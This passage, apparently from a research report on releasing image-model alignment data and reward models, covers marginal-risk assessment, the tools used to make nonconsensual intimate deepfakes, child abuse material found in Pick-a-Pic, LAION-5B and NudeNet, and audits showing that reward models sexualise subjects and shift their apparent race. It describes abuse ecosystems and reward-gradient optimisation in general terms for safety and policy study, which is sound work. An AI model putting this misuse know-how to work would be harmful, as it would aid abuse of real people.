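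The paper itself is mainly an attention hazard, meaning that it draws attention to a possible misuse, although a full list of settings also makes deployment easier. Ovadya and Whittlestone count ease of reproduction among the things that help people with harmful aims. This conflicts directly with scientific openness, because clear documentation and a tested installation help all users, whatever their purpose.

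They also warn of a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that seem harmless become dangerous together. An example could be a reward model for nudity and a generator that can imitate a particular person's face. The team releasing the first may not know about the second, so it cannot fully assess the risk by examining its own files.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor and colleagues developed a six-step assessment of marginal risk and applied it to non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent).

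1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the threat comes mostly from individuals and online groups, who target both public figures and people they know.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the release. People had long used Photoshop for this purpose, and users of a single chat bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social-media companies can remove such images, and a non-profit organisation, Stop NCII, coordinates removals across platforms.
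4. Look for evidence of added risk. People can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use the result far more easily than Photoshop.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many generators run on a phone or laptop, so preventing their spread is no longer feasible, but acting against versions tailored for abuse is.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether abuse would move to smaller or encrypted services.

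They concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk for this kind of abuse. Yoon and colleagues' defence is therefore a claim about their own method and cannot justify releasing image models in general.

The framework leads to different conclusions for different reward models. A model that detects stray lettering raises little concern even at the first step, because it is hard to name anyone who would use it to cause serious harm. A model that detects nudity could obviously be misused, but classifiers for explicit images are already public, so a small new one would probably add little risk. A model trained on scarce or illegal material could add much more, and its developers would need strong evidence to justify releasing it.

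Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not enough on its own to decide whether to release something. It doesn't cover how to weigh the risks against the benefits of openness or the harm of withholding something useful, and it can't be used to assess dangers that nobody has thought of. It may also show that several organisations need to act together without giving them a way to do so.

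### Disputes about the baseline

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of open models by comparison with existing alternatives. But Tse and colleagues found in November 2026 that most evaluations still did not make this comparison systematically. They add that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow, because others can fine-tune the model later.

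Most criticism of marginal risk concerns what to compare a release with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers of large language models use the two inconsistently, and it warns against a shift towards the second. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* considers marginal risk a generally sensible measure but objects to policies that let some companies relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

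The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a fixed historical baseline is clear and consistent, but a developer using one could fall behind competitors that take fewer precautions.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects to judging each contribution to a risk on its own. If ten companies each add 1% to a risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%, even though each company's contribution looks small. Releases of research files can add up in a similar way. If ten releases in a row each reduce the effort needed for some kind of misuse by a fifth, only about 11% of the original effort remains, even though each publisher could fairly say that their release changed little.

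This objection applies more strongly to a series of increasingly convenient tools than to a reward model that anyone could rebuild in an afternoon, because withholding that model would hardly slow the trend. To guard against a drifting baseline, an alignment team can compare its release both with what was possible before any release of this kind and with what is possible now.

### What abusers of open image models use

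Much of the recent evidence concerns add-on files called LoRAs (low-rank adapters), which change what a generator produces without replacing all its weights. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, which had been downloaded about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Of these models, 80% were also tagged as LoRAs. They checked just over 2,000 models of real people by hand, and 96% depicted women. One user had uploaded 975 of the models tagged "Celebrity", and about half of the uploaders had shared only one.

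These figures don't measure how many abusive images were made. Someone who downloads a model may make no images or thousands, and some users may have made innocent portraits. Only 14.5% of the models tagged "Celebrity" were also tagged "sexy", and very few had an explicit tag. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that creators avoided explicit descriptions to stay within the site's rules, so the tags probably understate how often the models were meant for sexual use.

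In May 2025, Civitai banned AI models of real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of the users it had identified earlier still appeared to have Hugging Face accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. Removing the files from one site did not remove the copies that people had kept.

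*Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what abusers exchange. It analysed 282,154 posts on the forum 4chan from June to November 2025, using a program to label most of them. About 12% mentioned at least one resource. The table lists the most common kinds of resource that people use directly to make images.

| Resource | Posts mentioning it |
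|---|---|
| LoRAs | 13,834 |
| Generators | 10,009 |
| Prompts | 6,209 |
| Graphical interfaces | 4,088 |
| Advice on hardware | 2,304 |
| Collections of pictures of a target | 1,869 |

Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban may have caused a brief rise in mentions of resources in July and August 2025. The data begin after the ban, so they cannot show whether activity was higher than before it.

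Lack of skill seems to keep some people from making images themselves. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for images received a response, and many users asked for tools to make their own. Of 71 named users who began posting images after taking part in the forum in other ways, 40 had previously been in contact with someone who gave instructions. This fits Ovadya and Whittlestone's view that ready-made products let more people cause harm, though it doesn't prove that the instructions made the difference.

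Other people use tools that require no skill. Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 Reddit posts and comments mentioning commercial applications that make fake nude images, two-thirds of them with a referral link. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, published in July 2026, examined browser-based image-editing tools on Hugging Face. It reported that 73% of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83% of those, or about 61% of all monitored requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the tools it audited showed any sign of checking their output.

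The OECD record *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) states that seven of nine tools produced fake nudes without any attempt to bypass a safeguard. In a letter on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee website (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan then asked Hugging Face how it had reviewed such tools before they became public. She also noted that nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

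### Whether anyone has traced misuse to alignment research

None of these investigations traces an abusive image to the code, labels or reward model of an alignment experiment. Medeiros and colleagues' resource categories include generators, LoRAs and prompts, but not reward models, preference labels or alignment code.

This is weak evidence that such use never happens. The researchers built their 4chan categories by reading 400 posts. Even if those posts were typical and none mentioned a reward model, up to about 0.75% of all posts, or roughly 2,100 in the full collection, could still mention one. Someone might also have used alignment code to tune a generator before sharing it. The finished file might show no sign of this, so investigators who count files by their tags would record it as just another model.

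A better reason to think such misuse is uncommon is that most of the abuse in these studies targets particular people, and a reward model for nudity or image quality doesn't help a generator depict them. A general-purpose generator usually cannot depict someone who isn't famous. A LoRA trained on that person's pictures adds this ability, and an editing tool starts from a photograph of them. Nor do people need a reward model to get explicit images, since existing generators produce them readily. The evidence therefore fits the distinction Yoon and colleagues draw, since the files most in demand are those that give a generator a new capability.

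That could change if reward models begin to offer something that abusers can't get more easily elsewhere. Ovadya and Whittlestone caution that a capability nobody has yet misused may be close to causing harm or far from it. They give the example of Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in a video. It had been public for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, and the work needed to do so had limited its misuse.

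## What released preference datasets contain

A preference dataset can contain harmful or illegal prompts and images, and its records may be detailed enough to show which choices came from the same person. These problems may go unnoticed until many people have copied the files. Pick-a-Pic had all of these problems and was later withdrawn.

### Collecting Pick-a-Pic

In 2023, only companies had large records of what users of image generators preferred. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application for creating a public record. A user typed a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. The researchers found users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit and asked them to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account.

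All users explicitly agreed that their interactions with the application could become part of a public dataset. The researchers anonymised the user IDs before publication. The training set in the paper has 583,747 comparisons on 37,523 prompts, made by 4,375 users, an average of 133 each.

Kirstain and colleagues tried to keep NSFW ("not safe for work") content, meaning sexual, violent or otherwise explicit material, out of their dataset. Their application blocked prompts containing any phrase on a list, and they banned users who generated NSFW content. Before publication, they removed data from banned users and any prompts with listed phrases. They acknowledged that some explicit prompts and images remained, and promised to reduce the number in later revisions.

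Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists the contents of each record: the prompt, both images, the name of the model behind each image, the user's choice, the time and a numeric user ID. The download is 202 GB, and its MIT licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the files. A second edition of v1 replaces the images with their URLs. CarperAI's *pickapic_v1_no_images_training_sfw* is a copy of v1 without images, labelled as safe for work, in a single 88.9 MB file.

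Version 2 of the Pick a Pic dataset has more than a million examples. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) reports 959,040 pairs in its training set, while *FestDPO* (2026) reports 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts. The lower figure probably leaves out ties, which a training method can't use if it needs a preferred image in each pair. The project also uploaded rawer data, including a separate collection of images that users had downloaded.

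### The audit of version 1

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, examined what the filters had let through. They drew ten random samples of 1,000 records from the v1 training set. From each record they kept the image the user had preferred, or one of the two at random after a tie, because a generator trained on the dataset would learn to imitate these images. They used Florence-2, an object-detection program, to label and locate the things and people in each image. They then counted how often labels occurred together and looked up the prompts behind combinations that seemed wrong.

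The dataset contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), pornography, and sexualised images of women, girls and children. Labels for nudity and underwear appeared alongside the label for a girl. Some prompts openly asked for child nudity or other sexually explicit material, which the filter's list of phrases had missed. Other prompts only described a woman in ordinary terms, but the generator produced a naked or sexualised figure. A filter that checks only prompts can't catch those images, even with a longer list of phrases.

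A recorded preference for an image doesn't always mean that the user wanted it. The application showed a new picture only after the user had judged the current pair, and the only way to avoid judging a pair was to change the prompt. Some users may have picked the less objectionable of two bad images.

Abdel Magid and colleagues don't say how many illegal images they found, so nobody can use their samples to estimate the total. The samples covered at most 1.7% of the training records and left out most of the rejected images. A team that wants to rule out illegal images has to check every image, because a sample can miss them. If 10,000 randomly chosen images contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 175 of the 583,747 preferred images.

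The researchers sent the dataset's creators the IDs of the records they had flagged. The creators responded promptly and took the dataset offline.

### After the withdrawal

It is unclear whether the official files have returned, but researchers were still using the data in late 2026. *FestDPO* relied on v2, and Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained on v1 in *Personalize at Test Time*. These researchers could have used copies saved before the withdrawal, which the MIT licence allows people to share. The audit covered only v1, and Abdel Magid and colleagues don't specify whether the creators also withdrew v2. Since v2 came from the same application, it may well contain the same kind of material.

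Models trained on Pick-a-Pic remained in use after the dataset was withdrawn. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2024) introduced Diffusion-DPO, a form of direct preference optimisation, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on 851,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, and human raters preferred the result to the original model, even when the original had an extra refinement stage. In October 2025, *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* still used the official Diffusion-DPO weights for comparison.

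Retraining the model is harder than testing it. The training command in a copy of the Diffusion-DPO instructions on Ecosyste.ms downloads Pick-a-Pic v2 from its creators' page and Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Runway's. Runway's files are gone, so the command now fails even if the dataset is available. Another team could use a different copy of the model, but it would still have to decide whether to download a dataset that may contain illegal images.

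### LAION-5B, a dataset of links

LAION-5B is a much larger collection, used to train Stable Diffusion and other base models. It pairs the web addresses of more than 5.8 billion images with text. The non-profit organisation LAION took the addresses from a public index of the web and never distributed the images.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B for known abuse images by comparing hashes, short strings computed from image files. Classifiers and searches for similar images found more candidates. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search found 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*,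 the researchers did not look at the images. They reported the image URLs to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which confirmed matches where it could.

LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was taking its datasets down. LAION (2024) later complained that a journalist had told it of the findings only one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. The creators of Pick-a-Pic acted when auditors wrote to them directly, and earlier notice would have let LAION act sooner too. But LAION had also received a warning. According to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, a message in August 2022 flagged a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, and one of the dataset's engineers didn't answer until March 2023.

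The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. To make it, LAION compared its entries with hashes supplied by three organisations.

| Source of the hashes | Number supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION removed 2,236 links in all, some of which matched more than one list. The shortest list produced the most matches, probably because Stanford had compiled it from this same dataset, using perceptual hashes, which also match resized or slightly altered copies of a picture. LAION compared cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files. A team that relied on one organisation's list of cryptographic hashes could therefore miss most of the known material.

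LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. That bound covers only images on the lists, so the dataset could still contain abuse images that no organisation had catalogued, or altered copies of known ones.

LAION also had to help people clean the copies they already held without giving them a list of links to abuse images, so it removed far more entries than it needed to. The main research version leaves out about 65 million entries that a classifier and a keyword filter had flagged. Users can compare it with the old dataset to get a list of everything to delete, but only about one entry in 29,000 on that list matched a known abuse image. A stricter version leaves out 176 million. Both versions are gated, and users must give their affiliation and agree to terms.

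Cleaning the dataset did not change the models trained on the original version. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes the Stanford report's view that the abuse images probably influenced those models, though not necessarily drastically. Repeated copies of an image were a particular concern because they reinforce a specific victim's likeness. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but, ABC News reports, called for the withdrawal of "tainted models".

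### NudeNet, a dataset for safety research

Researchers who build safety tools can run into the same problem, because they need examples of what the tool should detect. NudeNet is a collection of more than 700,000 images from the web for training a classifier that recognises nudity. *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that it had been available since June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, and that more than 250 academic works had cited or used it. A review of 50 of those works found that 13 had used the images and 29 had used the trained classifier.

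The Canadian Centre for Child Protection matched around 680 images in the dataset to suspected or verified abuse material in its own records, according to Unpublished's *Dataset used to train AI models contains child sex abuse images* (2025). More than 120 showed victims in Canada and the United States. The centre sent Academic Torrents a removal notice, and the dataset was then taken down, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349*.

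That is about one image in 1,000, compared with one link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because the checks differed, but a higher rate in NudeNet is unsurprising. People gathered its images because they showed naked bodies, and some came from adult sites and social media, where nobody had verified the subjects' ages.

In its statement on the case, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection asks distributors and users of training data to take steps to keep such images out, if necessary with help from organisations that can lawfully verify them. It says distributors should also give users a way to report what they find, and research ethics boards should ask where a project's data come from and require reasonable precautions before approving it. The recommendation to ethics boards would affect people who download a dataset as much as those who publish one. Researchers on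 13 projects had worked with photographs of abused children, presumably while trying to prevent harm.

### Publishing labels at lower risk

Hash matching removes only images that are already on a list, so a second team loses almost nothing when it is used. The Stanford Internet Observatory recommends it for all new image collections, and LAION advises research groups to obtain lists from child-protection organisations. It works best on photographs from the web. Alignment experiments mostly produce new pictures that are on no list, so matching would probably have missed the generated images that auditors found in Pick-a-Pic. A team therefore also needs a classifier that examines the pictures themselves. It should decide beforehand whom to contact if the classifier flags something, because the law may not allow researchers to keep a suspected image while they investigate.

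Another option is to publish the labels without the images, as in CarperAI's copy of Pick-a-Pic, which is less than 1/2,000 the size of the original download. Other researchers can use such a file to study the prompts and count how often each model won, but they can't train a reward model on the images or ask new raters to judge them. Removing the images also leaves any harmful prompts in the dataset.

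A preference dataset can list web addresses for its images instead of including the files. If the team releasing the dataset also hosts the images, it can delete a harmful one, and that address will stop working in every copy of the list. But anyone who has already downloaded the image still has it, and if the server shuts down, only the labels remain. LAION had less control because its links led to other people's websites.

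A team can publish the prompt, seed, exact model version and sampler settings for each generated image so that others can regenerate it. In the stray-text task of Yoon and colleagues, the prompt was always the same, so a few kilobytes of seeds and labels would have covered about 600 images. Users of Pick-a-Pic v1 can't regenerate its images this way, because its records include the model's name but have no field for the seed.

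The same seed may not produce exactly the same picture on another computer, so the team can publish a perceptual hash of each image to let others check that their version closely matches what the rater saw. To regenerate images from later rounds of labelling, others also need the reward model from that round. The team must leave out the seeds of any harmful images, because publishing a prompt and seed that reliably produce an illegal picture is little safer than publishing the picture.

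Harmful images are sometimes found in a dataset only after publication. The team can then release a new numbered version that states how many records were removed, so that later papers can name the version they used. Results from the old version may no longer be exactly reproducible. Removing 100 records would hardly affect a reward model trained on half a million, but removing 5 of 30 malign images could noticeably change a small one. In an experiment on nudity or violence, the removed images are also likely to be the malign examples from which the reward model learned. Retraining on the cleaned data and publishing the new result would at least give other teams a figure they can reproduce.

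LAION's method of hiding the removed links would not work for a 600-image dataset, because anyone who compared the two versions would see which images had been removed. A small team should therefore withdraw the old version completely, including any copy in the hosting site's file history, and ask people who downloaded it to delete their copies.

Deleting the whole dataset is the fastest response, but it does the most harm to reproducibility. It is a reasonable first step while the team finds out how much is affected, and both LAION and Pick-a-Pic's creators seem to have thought so. If the deletion is permanent, other researchers can still test the published weights but can no longer trace a fault in them to the labels. The team can limit the loss by keeping online the code, the rater instructions and any labels it has checked.

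### The people who supply the labels

Pick-a-Pic's raters were unpaid volunteers who judged images for their own prompts. Kirstain and colleagues explained that Xu and colleagues instead employed crowd workers for ImageReward, another large dataset, and gave them criteria to follow. Kirstain and colleagues also noted that the ImageReward data was still unreleased in 2023, but Xu and colleagues have since published it. Human Preference Dataset v2 (HPD v2) was meant to be larger and less biased than earlier collections. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes its labels as cleaner than Pick-a-Pic's, though not free of bias.

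| | Pick-a-Pic v1 | ImageReward's data | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 4,375 volunteers using a web application | Crowd workers | Recruited annotators |
| Prompts | The raters' own | 8,878 from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts | Several sources, including DiffusionDB prompts edited by a language model |
| Size | 583,747 training comparisons | 136,892 comparisons | 798,090 choices on 433,760 pairs |
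| Task | Pick one of two images or declare a tie | Score match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank the images | Rank a group of images, with quality ahead of match with the prompt |
| Licence | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

The descriptions of the ranking tasks come from the 2026 paper by Abdel Magid and colleagues, and the information about HPD v2's licence comes from *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025).

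These differences affect what a choice means. ImageReward's rater instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste of those compared in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026). Pick-a-Pic users could choose for any reason, and only they knew what they had hoped to see. When friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. A team that relabels Pick-a-Pic with new raters should therefore expect many disagreements with the original labels, even if everyone is careful.

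To measure such disagreement, researchers need several people's votes on the same pair. Pick-a-Pic v1 lists each choice separately with the user's ID number, but a pair normally has only one vote because the images were made for that user. HPD v2 is more helpful because an update added each annotator's answers to the test data, according to PyPI's *HPS v2* (2023), so researchers can see more than the majority verdict.

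Consent also varies. Pick-a-Pic's users agreed to publication before they made any choices. For the predecessor of HPD v2, researchers collected about 25,000 ratings from a Discord channel run by Stability AI. People who voted there may not have expected their votes to become training data. A team that recruits its own raters can easily avoid this problem by asking for permission to publish before labelling starts and explaining that nobody can recall a file once it is public.

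An anonymous user number gives a rater limited protection, because it links all of that person's prompts, choices and times of use. If someone had posted a Pick-a-Pic image and its prompt under their own name, others could match them to their number, and so to everything else they had typed into the application. Such records also reveal a person's taste. Bai and colleagues grouped v1 choices by user number, fitted a separate preference model to each of 631 people, and predicted about 77% of the choices they had held back. They aimed to personalise images and did not try to identify anyone.

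Removing the numbers would prevent this, but then no one could tell whether an odd result came from one unusual rater. For a small-feedback experiment, it is enough to give each rater a random code and replace the exact time with the batch number. But a code offers little anonymity if there are only three raters and the paper thanks them by name.

Finally, raters may have to look at disturbing pictures. ImageReward's workers scored images for harmlessness, so they inevitably saw some harmful ones. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* required paid raters to tick a box acknowledging that its survey might contain adult content, even though the test prompts had been filtered. A warning lets people decline, but someone who needs the money may feel unable to. Filtering the images with a classifier first would spare raters some of the worst, but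 the team would need to report how many it removed, or the share of harmful images would look lower than it was.

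## Releasing reward models trained on human labels

Pick-a-Pic's creators withdrew their dataset, but PickScore, the reward model they had trained on it, stayed public. In October 2026, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* still used PickScore to fine-tune image generators, together with a newer reward model trained on about 5 million votes. PickScore's weights are a 3.94 GB file on Hugging Face (*PickScore_v1*). The file includes no prompts, pictures or user numbers, but the weights retain a good deal of the information in the dataset.

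### What the weights carry over

A reward model trained on human labels partly learns the raters' taste, which researchers influence when they choose the raters. For HPSv3, a reward model in the Human Preference Score (HPS) series, 20 professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *HPSv3*). Prospective raters then had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Someone who agreed with the artists 80% of the time would pass this test 63% of the time, and someone who agreed 60% of the time would pass only 5% of the time. The test therefore keeps out careful people with different tastes as well as careless ones. This may partly explain why average agreement rose to 76.5%, from 59.9% in the previous dataset, HPD v2.

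The HPSv3 model card (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows how often each reward model picked the same image as the human raters in several datasets.

| Reward model | ImageReward's raters | Pick-a-Pic's users | HPD v2's raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% |

Of the three reward models, PickScore best predicts the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users, and HPS v2 best predicts those of HPD v2's raters. But HPS v2 is slightly better than ImageReward at predicting the preferences of ImageReward's own raters.

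The instructions given to raters also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues told ImageReward's raters that fidelity and harmlessness usually matter more than how closely an image matches the prompt. Their guidelines allowed nudity when the prompt called for art but treated it as a violation in pictures of real people. People who rank images with ImageReward apply these rules approximately, even if they haven't read them.

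Raters can also pass on preferences that nobody asked about. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 people ranked sets of four faces that they believed to be AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give a higher rank to the face they considered more attractive. This happened even when they were asked to judge image quality, though the effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

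The researchers then edited 40 facial features one at a time and recorded how the scores changed. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.30 for ImageReward. PickScore and HPS v2 were fine-tuned from CLIP, an image-and-text network that showed no such pattern, so the bias probably came from the preference labels. ImageReward's lower figure may reflect the instructions given to its raters, which put less weight on personal taste. But its raters and underlying network were also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions.

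According to the supplement to *HPSv3* (2025), the datasets behind PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2 often have more than 100 images for a single prompt, which gives a few prompts a large influence on the reward models. HPSv3's training set includes a random sample of Pick-a-Pic, so the harmful material in that dataset may have affected HPSv3 too.

### A gradient that others can follow

Filtering requires only scores, but anyone with the weights can also compute the score's gradient. ReNO, a noise-optimisation method, passes this gradient back through a frozen generator to the starting noise, z, and repeats the following update:

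z_new = z + η · ∇[K(z) + λ · R(G(z, prompt), prompt)]

Here G is the generator, R is the reward model, η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the reward. K is a regularisation term that helps keep the noise similar to ordinary random noise.

*Attractive Faces* tests ReNO with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Twenty steps raised the average HPS v2.1 score of images from the generator PixArt-α from 0.284 to 0.348. The original scores had a standard deviation of 0.009, so this was a rise of about seven standard deviations. The best of 64 ordinary images would typically score only a little over two standard deviations above the original average. If the scores were normally distributed, finding an image seven standard deviations above the original average by filtering would take roughly a trillion attempts.

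The faces also stopped matching the prompt. A separate classifier rated their attractiveness at 0.15 on average before optimisation and 0.87 afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This weakens the argument that alignment methods give a generator no new abilities, because nobody would see a one-in-a-trillion image without the gradient.

### The 2026 audit: sexualised images

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to examine how reward models change pictures of people. They optimised images with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2, CLIP and LAION's aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt. The base models, SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α, each generate an image in one step. ReNO updated the starting noise 100 times and kept the base models' weights fixed.

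The researchers also included a baseline score that depends only on fine detail in the image, not on training data. The main text describes this score as rewarding fine detail, but the formula in the appendix penalises it. A team repeating the experiment would need the code to tell which is correct.

The prompts asked for full-body photos of a female or male person. Many also specified one of six racial or ethnic groups, one of 35 everyday situations, such as eating pizza or riding a bike, or both. None asked for sexual content. The researchers measured each image before and after optimisation in two ways:

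- **NSFW rate.** A classifier released by the company Freepik sorted images into neutral, low, medium and high. Everything except neutral counted as NSFW.
- **Skin exposure.** A program divided the area of visible body skin by the total area of body skin, face, clothing and hair.

PickScore caused the largest increases in both. On average, it raised the NSFW rate by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. Combining PickScore with PixArt-α produced the largest increase in the NSFW rate, 25 points.

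ImageReward also produced a gender gap in the NSFW rate on SD-Turbo, even though its raters had instructions to consider harmlessness. Telling raters to mark down harmful images therefore does not ensure that a reward model will steer an image generator away from them.

The NSFW figures depend on Freepik's classifier and include mild cases, because "low" counts as NSFW. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers may flag some groups' bodies more readily than others. If this one flags women too readily, the gap between 19 and 7 points could be overstated. The classifier is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the skin measure uses a different program and shows a similar ratio.

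Fine-tuning experiments also suggest the problem is not specific to ReNO. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning with PickScore produced more NSFW images than fine-tuning with HPS v2, even with innocuous prompts. Fine-tuning with PickScore also made the images more attractive, which helps explain why people still use it.

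### The 2026 audit: race and gender

For another test, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. They first searched for starting noise that would make the generator produce a member of a particular group, such as a Black female doctor. They then optimised that noise with each reward model and checked whether the person in the picture had changed.

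The classifier assigned race and gender by comparing each image's CLIP representation with the average for portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender. The table shows the share of images that began as non-White and that the classifier labelled White after optimisation.

| Reward model | Non-White images labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
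| CLIP | 36.2% |

For images of Black subjects, the share was over 80% with both HPS v2 and ImageReward. Images that began as White almost always stayed White. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed the label to male in more than 39% of the images that began as female.

The reward models probably caused much of the change. If the specially chosen noise were just fragile, any disturbance would return the generator to the people it usually draws, so maximising and minimising the score should have had similar effects. But when the researchers minimised the score, non-White subjects kept their original classification more often, and with HPS v2 and ImageReward, more images of other groups became Black.

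The researchers also collected sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender and scored them directly with the same prompts. HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average and Asian subjects lowest, even when the prompt described someone as dishonest. Of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences, about 27 named an occupation. Subjects generally scored higher when their gender matched that of most people in the job. But men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do, while the reverse did not occur.

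*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) built a similar test with generated images of people of different genders and ethnicities. Abdel Magid and colleagues say it found gender and racial preferences in the datasets behind HPS and PickScore.

The exact race figures are less certain than the direction of the effect. The classifier uses CLIP, the model HPS v2 was fine-tuned from, and it compares pictures of people at work with studio portraits. Changes in lighting or style could affect its labels. The search for starting noise also failed more often for some groups than others, so the groups differed in size. Having people label a few hundred of the images from before and after optimisation would show how far to trust the percentages.

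The comparison between reward models is also imperfect because ReNO's default settings weight each one differently, with λ at 5 for HPS v2, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP. The weights can't be compared directly because the models' scores have different scales, but a stronger overall influence on the optimization could account for part of the gap between 89.2% and 36.2%.

All the optimisation tests used one method and single-step generators. The results may differ for guidance, fine-tuning or multi-step generators. *Attractive Faces* found that fine-tuning with HPS v2.1 and PickScore made faces younger and more female. So fine-tuning can also change who appears in the pictures, but the direction of the change depends on the reward model, the prompts and the generator.

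### Weights without the data

A reward model such as PickScore can stay public even after its dataset becomes unsafe to share. Its weights don't store the training images as files, so nobody can browse them, and it outputs only a score. The weights also combine the choices of thousands of users, so they don't list what any one person typed or preferred.

Without the data, though, outsiders can't find out why a reward model behaves as it does. PickScore may favour sexualised images because users chose them over ordinary ones, because the dataset contained many explicit prompts, or because CLIP already had a similar tendency. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* attributes the tendency to the explicit prompts. To test that explanation, someone would have to remove the records containing those prompts, retrain the model and repeat the measurements.

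The loss of a dataset can also affect later models. Ma and colleagues list the Pick-a-Pic pairs that they used for HPSv3 but refer users to Pick-a-Pic's own repository for the images. A team without those images can't retrain HPSv3 exactly.

HPS v2.1 was trained on "higher quality datasets", according to an update in its GitHub repository. Its developers released the training set of HPD v2.0 in the same update, but retraining on that older set would not necessarily reproduce v2.1.

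### What the main releases include

The table compares three established reward models with two newer ones. One of the newer models, HPSv3, came out in August 2025. The other, described in Hugging Face's *SD3.5 Latent Reward Model*, is little known and was trained on Pick-a-Pic v1. Its model card is the most candid of the five.

| | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS v2 | HPSv3 | SD3.5 latent reward model |
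|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Scoring example; linked repository | Training, scoring and tests | Scoring package | Training and scoring | Scoring example |
| Labels | Released, then withdrawn | Yes | Yes, with individual answers for test pairs | Yes, with vote counts for newly rated pairs | Relies on Pick-a-Pic v1 |
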